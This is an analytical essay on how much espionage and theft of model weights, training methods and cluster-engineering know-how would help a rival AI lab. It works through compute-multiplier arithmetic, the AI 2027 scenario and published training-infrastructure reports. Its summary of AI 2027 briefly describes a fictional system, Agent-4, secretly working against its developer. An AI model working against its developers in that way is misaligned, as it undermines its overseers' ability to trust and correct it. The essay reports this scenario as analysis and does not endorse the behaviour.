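The six-month delay includes the time for the information to reach the rival, for the rival's engineers to adapt it, and for them to use it in a new training run. Epoch AI suggests that the run alone would take three months, and says that a company copying a model at its release would lose at least that much time while the leader moved ahead. A source inside the lab can shorten the delay by passing on a method before the leader has finished the model that uses it.

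Dean assumed both kinds of theft in his forecast for AI 2027. In the scenario, China has spies at the leading American company from the start and stays about six months behind, then steals a model's weights in early 2027. Its last spy remains in place until August of that year. If Coxon is right that spies are already inside OpenAI and Anthropic, a standing leak would be the more relevant case today.

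### How much time a lead buys

A company with a secure lead could delay a dangerous model while it ran more safety tests. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that theft would remove this option. He wrote that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make very advanced AI safe, but a lead of one to two months would mean a race with "no room at all to get safety right".

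The same model can be used to test this claim. A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current level, so it is also the longest the leader can stop improving without being overtaken. The table gives that time for a rival that starts with the same number of chips and doubles the efficiency of its methods each year through its own research.

| Leader's advantage in methods | Rival's chips stay the same | Rival's chips grow 5x a year |
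|---|---|---|
| 3x, well protected | 19 months | 6 months |
| 10x, well protected | 40 months | 12 months |
| 100x, well protected | 80 months | 24 months |
| Standing leak with six months' delay | 6 months | 2 months |

Aschenbrenner expected American secrets to be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute, if the labs could keep them. If the rival's compute grows fivefold a year, that advantage gives a lead of one to two years, which matches his figure. After the leak, the lead is about two months, which is also close to what he feared. His argument is therefore consistent, but it relies on secret methods giving an advantage much larger than threefold. If the true advantage is only threefold, perfect security gives a lead of about six months at the same growth rate, and the leak shortens it by about four months.

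The table also leaves out the leader's advantage in chips, which a thief cannot copy. If the rival started with a tenth of the leader's computing power, it would be about 14 months behind, instead of two, even with a standing leak. This reassured Aschenbrenner less, because he thought China might eventually build data centres faster than the United States. Ho thinks the gap in computing power is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less certain about the longer term.

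Theft shortens the time available for caution, probably by more than half. Whether enough time remains depends at least as much on chips as on theft.

### The stolen model in AI 2027

The best-known story about such a theft is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which is based on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and its authors' judgement. The American company in the story is OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

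The scenario AI 2027 imagines that in mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its fictional lab DeepCent is around six months behind OpenBrain, a fictional American lab. Chinese intelligence regularly steals OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, but stealing weights is much harder, and it may get only one chance before OpenBrain tightens its security. China's leaders decide to wait for a better model than the current one, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research into algorithms. OpenBrain notices the theft almost immediately, and the United States responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

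By August, DeepCent has the stolen model working and has trained it further, but it is two months behind OpenBrain. It is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as much computing power. The US government has also caught the last Chinese spy, through measures such as wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, so DeepCent will have to train its own models from now on.

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company, and they ask for it to be shut off until they understand why. Managers and officials reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would hand the lead to China. The scenario then has one ending in which OpenBrain slows down and another in which it races on. The strongest argument for continuing is that OpenBrain leads by only two months, though even a lead that small does not force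 the company to continue.

The story is not evidence that such a theft will happen. Its authors said that they were substantially less certain about events after 2026, and that events in 2027 could plausibly run about five times faster or slower. In July 2025 they moved their median forecast for a superhuman AI programmer a year and a half later. The most useful parts of the story are those that agree with the simpler model above. Constant theft of methods keeps DeepCent in the race but does not let it win, and a shortage of chips limits the value of even a complete theft.

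### When AI does the research

Agent-2 is worth stealing because it can do AI research. A stolen method raises a rival's efficiency once, but a stolen copy of Agent-2 also speeds up the rival's later improvements.

*AI 2027* measures this with a research speed-up. A speed-up of three means that a company makes three years' ordinary progress in methods in one year. A leader that would otherwise improve threefold a year would then improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3). A rival still improving twofold a year would fall behind by a factor of 13.5 every year. If the rival stole the model and got the same speed-up, it would improve eightfold a year, and the gap would widen by a factor of about 3.4 a year instead. As *AI 2027* points out, these rates could not last long, because the easiest discoveries would soon run out.

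An ongoing leak of methods would be worth less in such a world. If the leader improved 27-fold a year, a rival using six-month-old secrets would be 5.2 times less efficient than the leader, compared with 1.7 times at today's assumed pace. This helps explain why China, which already has the secrets in the scenario, takes such a risk to get the weights.

Earlier thefts could also matter more. Wildeford and Bearman argue that a country that has closed the gap through distillation, smuggled chips or other means will start this cycle of AI-assisted research from a stronger position than it could have reached alone. They write mainly about distillation, whose effect they admit is disputed, but the argument would apply equally to stolen training methods.

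The strength of the cycle is uncertain. Researchers try to estimate how much efficiency rises when the total research effort so far doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each round of improvement can arrive faster than the last, and if it less than doubles, the process slows down. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent a runaway acceleration, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and past progress came partly from larger training runs. In that case, a stolen AI researcher would be worth least to the rival with the fewest chips, and the leader might pull further ahead because it could run more copies of its own.

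So far there are only partial measurements of how much AI speeds up research inside a lab. One, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, is the share of working days on which the people who work on OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed a very demanding piece of code. It rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. Epoch AI treats this as a sign that AI is helping them, but it measures only programming, and a lab also needs ideas worth testing and the chips to test them on.

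## How stolen engineering know-how makes large runs workable

Engineering know-how increases the number of useful operations that the same chips perform each day, so a rival that steals it gains much as if it had bought more chips. A simple formula shows where the gain comes from:

useful output = chips × peak speed × utilisation × share of time spent training

Utilisation counts only the time when training is under way. The last term accounts for the hours when training stops because a machine has failed or engineers are changing the code. At 30 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips that train 80 per cent of the time do the work of 2,400 perfect chips (10,000 × 0.30 × 0.80). If utilisation rises to 45 per cent and the chips train 95 per cent of the time, they do the work of 4,275, about 1.8 times as many. Without these improvements, the rival would have needed about 7,800 extra chips to get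 the same result.

These percentages are illustrative, though 30 per cent lies within the range that Denain and Wu assumed for the H800. A factor of 1.8 has the same effect as a compute multiplier of 1.8. If methods improve threefold a year, this gain equals about six months of progress for a rival whose stock of chips is fixed, and less than three months for one whose compute also grows fivefold a year.

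A lab can keep finding better methods for years, but engineering gains are limited because no cluster can exceed its peak speed. A lab that has already reached 45 and 95 per cent could multiply its output by at most 2.3, and in practice by much less.

### Splitting a model among thousands of chips

In a single training run on 10,000 chips, all the chips work on the same model and have to exchange results at every step, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole run and one failure can stop it. If the chips were instead split into ten separate runs of 1,000, a failure in one would not stop the other nine.

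Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, is too large for one chip. It has about a trillion weights. According to the lab's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the weights and the running totals of their corrections take up about 6 terabytes, while each of the H800 chips Moonshot used holds only 80 gigabytes. Moonshot split the model's layers into 16 successive stages and spread each stage over 16 chips, so one copy of the model occupies 256 chips, or 32 machines. To use a larger cluster, Moonshot adds copies and gives each one different text. Engineers can use the same layout for small experiments and the full run, which speeds up research because they don't have to redesign it each time.

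K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 384 small sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only 8 of them. This saves arithmetic, but the experts are on different chips, so tokens constantly move between them. *Searching for Plans You Can Actually Build* (2026) puts this traffic at 32 to 47 per cent of each step's time in commercial training. If the chips were idle during all of that time, a lab that moved the tokens while the chips did other useful arithmetic would train 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast.

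An experienced lab knows how to arrange that overlap and which arrangement suits which model. K2's design closely follows DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek had published a schedule called DualPipe for overlapping traffic with arithmetic. Moonshot rejected it because it doubles the memory needed for weights and corrections, which was too much for a model with a trillion weights. A newcomer who copied DeepSeek's plan might have discovered this only after building it. The best plan also changes with the task. DeepSeek-V3 spreads its experts over 64 chips in training but over as many as 320 when it writes answers. Reinforcement learning involves both training and writing answers, so a lab has to master more than one plan.

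Poor engineering can also cancel the benefit of a good method, so a thief who steals the method may need the engineering too. In Moonshot's small-scale tests, a model that used one in 48 of its experts needed 1.69 times less computation to reach the same error as one that used one in eight. Moonshot warned that the sparser design makes the infrastructure more complex. If a less experienced lab adopted the design and the complexity cut its utilisation from 35 to 20 per cent, it would end up slightly worse off than before (1.69 × 20 ÷ 35 = 0.97).

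Even good engineers learn much of this know-how during the run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs on 9,600 Nvidia chips at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. ByteDance started each run with a basic version of its code and kept improving it. By the end, utilisation was 1.25 times its starting level in a three-month run and 1.58 times in a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model. If the improvement was steady, having the final code on the first day would have saved about nine days of the longer run and five or six of the shorter one. At $2 per chip-hour, nine days on that cluster cost about $4 million.

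ByteDance could not have learned all of this from smaller tests. Wan and colleagues say that settings tuned on small clusters are often poor choices for large ones, and that some code errors appear only at full size. A newcomer has to use time on the whole cluster to learn these lessons.

### Restarting after failures

Hardware failures become more frequent as a run uses more chips. In 2024 Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3 model took 16,384 H100 chips 54 days, with a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, according to Wan and colleagues. That is roughly 470 failures, or one for about every 45,500 chip-hours. At that rate, a single chip would run for around five years before causing a failure, and a cluster of 10,000 chips would have one every four and a half hours.

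How much this matters depends on how long the lab takes to recover:

share of time spent training = 1 − (time lost per failure ÷ time between failures)

The next table applies Meta's failure rate to runs of different sizes and compares a lab that loses 55 minutes per failure with one that loses 14.

| Chips in one run | Time between failures | Share spent training, 55 minutes lost | Share spent training, 14 minutes lost |
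|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46 hours | 98% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 4.6 hours | 80% | 95% |
| 16,384 | 2.8 hours | 67% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 27 minutes | none | 49% |

The slow lab loses little time on 1,000 chips and a fifth of its time on 10,000. On 100,000 it never makes progress, because the next failure happens before it has recovered from the last. The calculation assumes that failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, which is only roughly true, and newer chips may fail more or less often than Meta's did.

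ByteDance's results, which its own engineers produced, are better than the faster lab's in the table. Wan and colleagues report that the company's system, ByteRobust, kept the three-month run training for up to 97 per cent of the time. They list 175 interruptions in that run, about one every 12 hours, so each lost roughly 22 minutes on average. The mixture-of-experts run had 125 interruptions in a month and spent a somewhat smaller share of its time training because it relied on more custom code.

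Much of the skill is in acting before the cause of a failure is fully known. When a job hangs, standard software may produce no message for 30 or 60 minutes. At $2 per chip-hour, 9,600 idle chips cost nearly $10,000 in the first half-hour. ByteRobust instead checks what the software on every machine is doing. Healthy machines should all be doing much the same thing, so it finds the ones that differ and removes the entire group they belong to. A group might contain eight machines of which only one or two are faulty, but losing a few good machines costs far less than leaving thousands of chips idle.

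ByteDance also keeps spare machines ready. It calculated that four spares would be enough 99 per cent of the time for a job on 1,024 machines. It saves the model's state far more often than usual, too. Many labs save only about every 30 minutes because saving interrupts training, but a failure then destroys all the work since the last save. In a test, saving after every step with a conventional method cut utilisation to 43 per cent of its normal level. ByteDance's method, which copies data to other machines while the chips are computing, kept it at 99 per cent.

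Engineers also learn from experience what to try first. In 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs, removing a machine that automatic checks had flagged solved about a third of the failures, trying again solved 23 per cent, and returning to an older version of the code solved 9 per cent. Only 1 per cent needed the most elaborate test. Wan and colleagues also traced 62 cases of one common memory error in large jobs and found that 41 came from the company's own code. A newcomer without this record might suspect the hardware first.

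### Keeping training stable

A run can also go wrong while every machine appears healthy. One danger is a loss spike, a sudden rise in the model's training error. If the model doesn't recover, engineers may have to go back to an earlier saved version and lose the training done since, skip the text that seemed to cause the spike, or change the settings.

Moonshot's report gives an unusually clear account of one cause of unstable training and how the lab fixed it. The lab wanted to use Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights, because models learned more from the same data with it than with the usual rule, AdamW. But Muon more often let attention scores, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word, grow out of control. In a test model with 53 billion weights, the scores soon passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to instability.

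The cure, which Moonshot calls QK-Clip, is to check the largest score in each part of the attention mechanism after every step. If that score, *S*, is above a limit *τ*, the training code shrinks the weights responsible so that the score falls by the factor

γ = *τ* ÷ *S*

Moonshot set the limit at 100, so a score of 400 gives a factor of 0.25. Because each score is the product of two quantities, in the simplest case the code halves the weights behind both. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and after about 30 per cent of the run the scores had settled enough that the limit no longer mattered.

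A lab that didn't know this rule could use AdamW and get less from its data, or use Muon and risk losing days of work on thousands of chips. The rule takes only a few lines to write down, so before Moonshot published it, one employee could have given it away in a short conversation.

Other problems have no such compact solution. One is silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without an error message. Because the chips combine their corrections at every step, one wrong number can spread to the entire model, and sabotage could pass for the same kind of fault. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of tests to find the faulty machines. In ByteDance's experience, Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70 per cent of such faults.

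For the cases that remain, ByteDance runs a smaller version of the job on groups of machines, then regroups the machines and runs it again. With 24 machines, the first round might use six groups of four and the second six different groups of four. If one group fails in each round, the faulty machine is the one that was in both groups. The groups have to preserve the way the real job divides its model, or the fault may not reappear.

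### What publications leave for a thief

Much of this know-how is now public, and newer models have added to it. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights that uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. By Moonshot's own figure, better architecture, data and training recipes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. According to the newsletter article *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot has also released the code for K3's attention calculations, for the traffic between experts, and for the isolated virtual machines in which the model practised tasks. Both rivals and American labs can download and use these tools.

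A thief could still gain time, because ByteDance had been using ByteRobust for more than a year when its engineers described it, and a source inside the company could have passed on the design much earlier. A thief could also get the working software, which anyone with only the paper would have to write and test on a large cluster. Wan and colleagues count about 20,000 lines of code for the main controller, 12,000 for the program that analyses hangs, and some 8,000 for two smaller parts.

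Publications also tend to report the design that worked, and rarely include the full log of what engineers tried, in what order, and how much each change helped. ByteDance's paper gives utilisation only relative to the lowest level in each run, so a competitor cannot tell whether its own cluster's utilisation is higher or lower.

The most valuable secrets may concern clusters larger than those these papers cover. ByteDance's two runs used 9,600 chips and Meta's used 16,384, while xAI has built a cluster of 100,000. At Meta's failure rate, even a lab that recovers in 14 minutes would waste half its time on a cluster that large, so any lab that trains well on one must have found a way to reduce failures or recover from them faster. But a Chinese lab would need about that many chips to make full use of the secret.

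### The files Linwei Ding took

Ding's files describe technology that affects several terms of the formula. The design of Google's own chips affects peak speed, and the company's network card and communication software affect utilisation. The software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer affects both utilisation and the time lost to failures.

Ding wanted to replicate Google's platform, but the files alone would not have been enough. Chip and network card designs are useful only to someone who can get the hardware made, and Epoch AI describes Chinese companies as held back by both export controls and lagging domestic production. Communication software written for Google's chips won't run on Nvidia's without extensive changes. The files about Google's graphics-chip systems were probably the easiest to use, since Chinese labs such as Moonshot and ByteDance also train on graphics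 chips.

Google's general methods could have been easier to use elsewhere than its code. A document explaining how Google schedules work on thousands of chips, or how it deals with broken ones, might have saved a young company like Zhisuan months of mistakes. The public descriptions of the files Ding took are not detailed enough to show whether they contained this. Such know-how would have been less useful to an established lab, and its value was falling. Ding took the files in 2022 and 2023, and by 2025 ByteDance was publishing its own account of how to keep nearly 10,000 chips working.

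### What does not transfer

Large companies write their cluster software around their own internal systems. ByteRobust, for example, replaces a standard component for storing cluster records with one that ByteDance built, and relies on the company's internal scheduler to assign machines. A thief who copied the code would have to rebuild those services or rewrite the parts that depend on them.

Some of the skill needed for large training runs is not recorded in the code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the spread of a recipe across files and people's memories as a weakness in a lab's defences, but it also means that a thief who gets only the files may miss part of the recipe. At ByteDance, engineers investigating a drop in speed found that one of their own diagnostic tools had removed a limit on the chips' clock frequency, which unexpectedly made the chips run slower. Few people would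 think to write a rule about that in advance, but an engineer who has seen it once will check for it next time.

This is one reason hiring an experienced engineer can be worth more than stealing files. The engineer can look at a slow cluster and suggest what to check. But such people are scarce and expensive. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of roughly two to one even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. It also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

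The rival also has to supply its own training data and electricity. Getting more output from the same chips helps only if there is enough good data to train on, and cluster software doesn't provide any. Moonshot had to stretch its supply by having a model rewrite existing texts. In one test, a model trained on ten rewritten versions of the same material answered 28.9 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8 per cent when the model read the original ten times. Knowing how to run chips faster also doesn't help a company that cannot get enough electricity for them.

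### Why the largest clusters gain most

If a rival owns 10,000 chips, raising their utilisation from 30 to 45 per cent and the share of time spent training from 80 to 95 per cent adds the equivalent of 1,875 chips running at full speed all the time. With 100,000 chips, it would add 18,750. A company with 1,000 chips gains little in absolute terms, and less in proportion as well. By the figures in the table, a run of that size already spends about 98 per cent of its time training even if the engineers are slow, so better recovery adds almost nothing and the total improvement falls from 1.8-fold to about 1.5-fold.

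A rival that already runs large clusters can also use stolen know-how sooner, because it has machines on which to test a new schedule and engineers who will recognise the problem it solves. But if those engineers are very good, there is less left to improve. ByteDance, at 97 per cent, could gain only 3 per cent from a perfect method of restarting. A company that has recently bought many chips and hasn't yet learned to run them together would probably gain the most from theft.

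### What export controls change

Suppose the leader has 100,000 chips at 45 and 95 per cent, and the rival has 10,000 at 30 and 80 per cent. The leader gets about 18 times as much useful output. If the rival stole everything the leader knows about running a cluster and could use all of it, the leader would still get ten times as much. A tenfold gap is roughly what separates compute-poor labs from the frontier, and Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations can close it. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

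A rival under export controls also has a stronger motive to steal engineering know-how, because it cannot make up for poor utilisation by buying more chips. Despite its engineering, Moonshot seems to be short of chips, which it needs to serve customers as well as to train models. It had to pause new subscriptions after the launch of K3 because it lacked compute, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

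American export controls also affect which know-how is useful. To comply with them, Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips than the H100 has. Moonshot trained K2 on the H800 and, according to *Kimi K2.5*, used it again for the next version. Slower links make it more important to transfer data between chips while they compute, so Chinese labs may know more about how to do this than American labs that never had slow links. A plan stolen from a lab with faster links might not suit them.

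Chinese companies can also get chips by smuggling or renting them through cloud services, as Epoch AI notes. A company that rents a cluster may leave much of the repair work to the cloud provider, so stolen know-how about handling broken machines would be less valuable to it. It still has to split its model across the chips and keep training stable. A flexible layout is more useful to a company that gathers chips gradually. Moonshot said it designed K2's training to cope with changing resources, and the run could use any multiple of 256 chips.

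A switch to Chinese-made chips would make some stolen software useless, because engineers write the fastest routines for a particular chip. But general methods for handling faults could become more valuable. Wan and colleagues found that isolating suspect machines was especially useful in the early months of a cluster with new hardware, when the tools for diagnosing it were still immature.

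## How much of the leaders' advantage is secret

Stolen know-how helps a rival only if the rival doesn't already have it, so the multiplier *m* depends on how far the leader's methods are ahead of the rival's own. If an American lab trains a stronger model than a Chinese lab mainly because it has more chips, stealing its methods will do little to close the gap. Nobody outside the labs can observe the lead in methods directly, but researchers can compare the scores of released models with the compute used to train them and see how much of the difference in scores compute doesn't explain.

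### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known argument for a very large *m* is Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Situational Awareness*. He started from the roughly threefold (3.2-fold) yearly improvement in training methods mentioned earlier and added expected gains from techniques that make a trained model more useful. He thought artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as a person, could arrive around 2027, and that methods might improve a hundredfold or more by then.

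Labs published nearly everything until about 2022, which in his view explained why freely available models were fairly good. By 2024 the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, and academics contributed little at the frontier. He therefore expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. If methods improve 3.2-fold a year, a two-year lead is equivalent to having 10 times as much compute and a four-year lead to having 100 times as much, which matches his estimate of 10 to 100 times.

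Aschenbrenner also thought that more chips might not make up for lacking some secrets. Labs were running short of text to train on, and he argued that without a new approach, such as reinforcement learning or synthetic data, even a much larger cluster would not produce a better model. For a rival without that approach, *m* would have no meaningful value. As a historical example, he cites Enrico Fermi's 1940 measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, which Fermi reluctantly kept secret. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got the measurement wrong and had no published figure to check it against. The German bomb project turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed it.

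He predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in 2026. Reinforcement learning did spread quickly, and other labs followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models of their own, but they may not have needed a leak. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, a skilled team may have needed little more than the knowledge that the approach worked.

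### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from its developer's own technology. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of weights times the number of tokens in its training data. Then they fitted this equation:

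ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

Here *y* is the score after a correction for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which accounts for the limit of 100 per cent. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50 to 69 per cent. The period term captures improvements across the whole field, and the company term captures how much better or worse a developer's models do than their compute and release date would predict. The remainder is specific to each model.

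Mertens and colleagues convert each of these effects to a compute multiplier by dividing it by 0.79 and raising ten to the result. For the period effect, this means that a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as a late 2024 model used to match its score. That is roughly a 3.5-fold improvement a year, close to Aschenbrenner's trend. The whole field shared this improvement, so a thief would gain nothing from it.

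Companies also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. Depending on the sample of models, company effects explain 14 to 34 per cent of the variation in scores. Compute explains 32 per cent of the variation among all models and 45 per cent among those from major developers.

The relevant comparison for a theft is between leading American labs and Chinese labs that already train strong models. The study doesn't report this comparison, but the published coefficients allow a rough calculation. The table gives the American company's efficiency divided by the Chinese developer's. Qwen is Alibaba's family of models, and "larger models" are those trained with more compute than the median for major developers.

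| American company | Over DeepSeek, all models | Over DeepSeek, larger models | Over Qwen, all models | Over Qwen, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.6x | 4.2x | 1.5x | 24x |
| Anthropic | 3.8x | 2.4x | 1.2x | 14x |
| Google | 2.7x | 1.1x | 0.9x | 6.1x |

Most of these ratios are below five, and Google's advantage over Qwen disappears when the sample includes all models. The figures are very uncertain. OpenAI's estimated efficiency relative to small developers is about 10, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to 79. The Chinese developer 01.AI has a higher estimate than OpenAI, at about 23, so the regression does not show that American companies have better methods in general.

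A company effect can also include more than secret know-how. Mertens and colleagues say it may reflect good datasets, careful engineering or the "teacher models" used in distillation. A thief who took only the method would not get the data or the teacher models. Some of what makes a company efficient may already be in its published papers.

Efficiency varies widely even within one company. After allowing for company and period, models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this gap comes from specialisation or from tuning a model for particular tasks. Even so, a thief could steal from a very efficient company and get the recipe for one of its less efficient models.

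### Why compute can dominate while methods still matter

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, but also that proprietary methods greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a lower level. The next table shows how both can be true by giving each factor's contribution, in log-odds, to two changes over the period. The first is the rise in the best score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The second is the fall in the size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 per cent, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

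| Factor | Best score, 30.2% to 84.6% | Smallest model, 16.6% to 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The compute behind the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold, so a company advantage of about twofold made little difference to its score. Nvidia's small model used a fiftieth of the compute of Google's earlier one, and the company advantage alone amounted to about a factor of ten in compute. A tenfold advantage would matter far more to a lab that can't buy more chips because of export controls.

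The regression leaves out reasoning models because no figures were available for the compute they use while answering. Mertens and colleagues say that including ten of them makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though compute remains the largest factor. The compute figures for the big closed models are only outsiders' estimates. Leaving out those 16 models doesn't change the main pattern, but it removes some of the labs a thief would most want to steal from. On a mathematics test, differences between companies matter somewhat more, perhaps because some developers concentrated on mathematics.

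### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help large runs much more than small ones, whereas a regression with one multiplier for each company assumes that a good method helps every model equally.

They trained transformers and the older LSTM networks at a range of sizes. The 7.9-fold difference reported earlier applies to a modest level of error. At a more demanding level the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer, and they extrapolate a gap of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. The multiplier grows because the transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. If error falls in proportion to *C* to the power −*a* with the old method and −*b* with the new one, then

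*m* = *k* × *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

where *k* is a constant and *C* is the compute that the old method needs. When *a* equals *b*, the method gives the same multiplier at every size. When *b* is larger, *m* keeps rising with *C*.

Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested gave the same multiplier at every size, and their combined gain was less than tenfold. The main exception, besides the transformer, was the Chinchilla finding about how to balance model size against data. It corrected a rule from a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, which wasted a larger share of compute in larger runs. At the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may be only 20-fold.

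From the tiny run to the 2023 level, the gain grows about 2.3-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If a secret method followed the same pattern and gave a leader a multiplier of five, a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute would get a multiplier of only about 2.2. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that algorithmic progress in general has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small budgets.

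A lack of chips makes it harder to discover training methods that help mainly at large scale. Such a method may look unremarkable in small experiments, or even make a small model worse, so a lab without the compute for large tests may discard it. A stolen log showing that the method works at scale would then be worth more to a lab with little compute, which could not have learned this alone.

The study also casts doubt on using the long-run trend in methods to estimate *m*, as Aschenbrenner did, because the rate of progress depends on which method researchers compare new ones against. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts transformers grow larger each year. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. Chinese labs already use mixture-of-experts transformers, so any gain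 from theft would be an improvement on those, not on the methods of 2012. According to Epoch AI, earlier estimates of software progress mostly left out this kind of dependence on scale.

However, this is a long extrapolation from very small models, and the total for 2023 is sensitive to small errors in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets or anything invented after 2023. Better settings for the LSTM could also have narrowed the gap. It is unknown whether the benefit of the secrets labs now hold grows with scale.

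### How cheaply a rival could rediscover a method

A secret is worth less if competitors can soon work it out for themselves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or the earlier models they were built on. Each estimate adds up the compute used for the experiments in the innovation's original paper.

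The table gives some of his estimates, with a cost based on the earlier example in which 10²⁵ operations cost $22 million.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the experiments | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | $20 |
| Transformer | Provides the basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $90 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model at a steady size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $300 |
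| FlashAttention | Performs the attention calculation faster | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,400 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the data needed for training across many chips | Negligible | Needs about 50 H100 chips |

These costs are much lower than what the researchers paid at the time, because chips have improved since. Small experiments would probably run less efficiently than the example assumes, which would raise the costs, but a company like DeepSeek could still easily afford all five. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they carry out the same mathematics in a better way and nobody has to train a full model to check the result. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and that they could also have developed about half with only eight H100 chips.

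He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival countries. Chinese researchers have clearly contributed to these methods. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations he lists for V3, although companies tend to cite their own work, which may inflate that count. So a rival may independently discover much of what it might otherwise steal, which would make those secrets less valuable.

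But these figures leave out most of the cost of research. Barnett counted the experiments in papers that announced a success, not the earlier failed ideas or the later tests at larger scale. Knowing which of a hundred ideas works could therefore save a rival far more than the $300 it might cost to confirm that idea.

The experiments are also getting larger. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett expects a typical innovation to need 10²⁴ operations by 2028 if that growth continues, which would cost about $2.2 million at the same price. Established Chinese labs could afford that, but not for many ideas. Barnett could study only published methods, so his list excludes anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has kept secret.

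### How efficiency spreads without closing the gap

Better methods can spread to everyone and still leave the companies with the most chips ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of an efficiency gain. The access effect makes an existing level of performance cheaper to reach. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect gives every developer a better model for the same money. A small company can therefore reach last year's frontier while large ones use the same improvement to move beyond it.

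In their model, performance depends on how much a company invests in compute, how many operations each dollar buys, and how efficiently its methods use those operations. Stealing know-how changes only that efficiency, so even after a complete theft the larger investor would still train the better AI model.

The simplest version of Pilz and colleagues' model assumes that improvements reach everyone. They then relax that assumption because large companies can hire top researchers and have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues wrote that frontier methods were by then spreading only through leaks or parallel discovery, and mainly through employees who changed companies. They agree with Aschenbrenner that leading labs have stopped publishing their methods, but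 they do not estimate how large an advantage this gives those labs.

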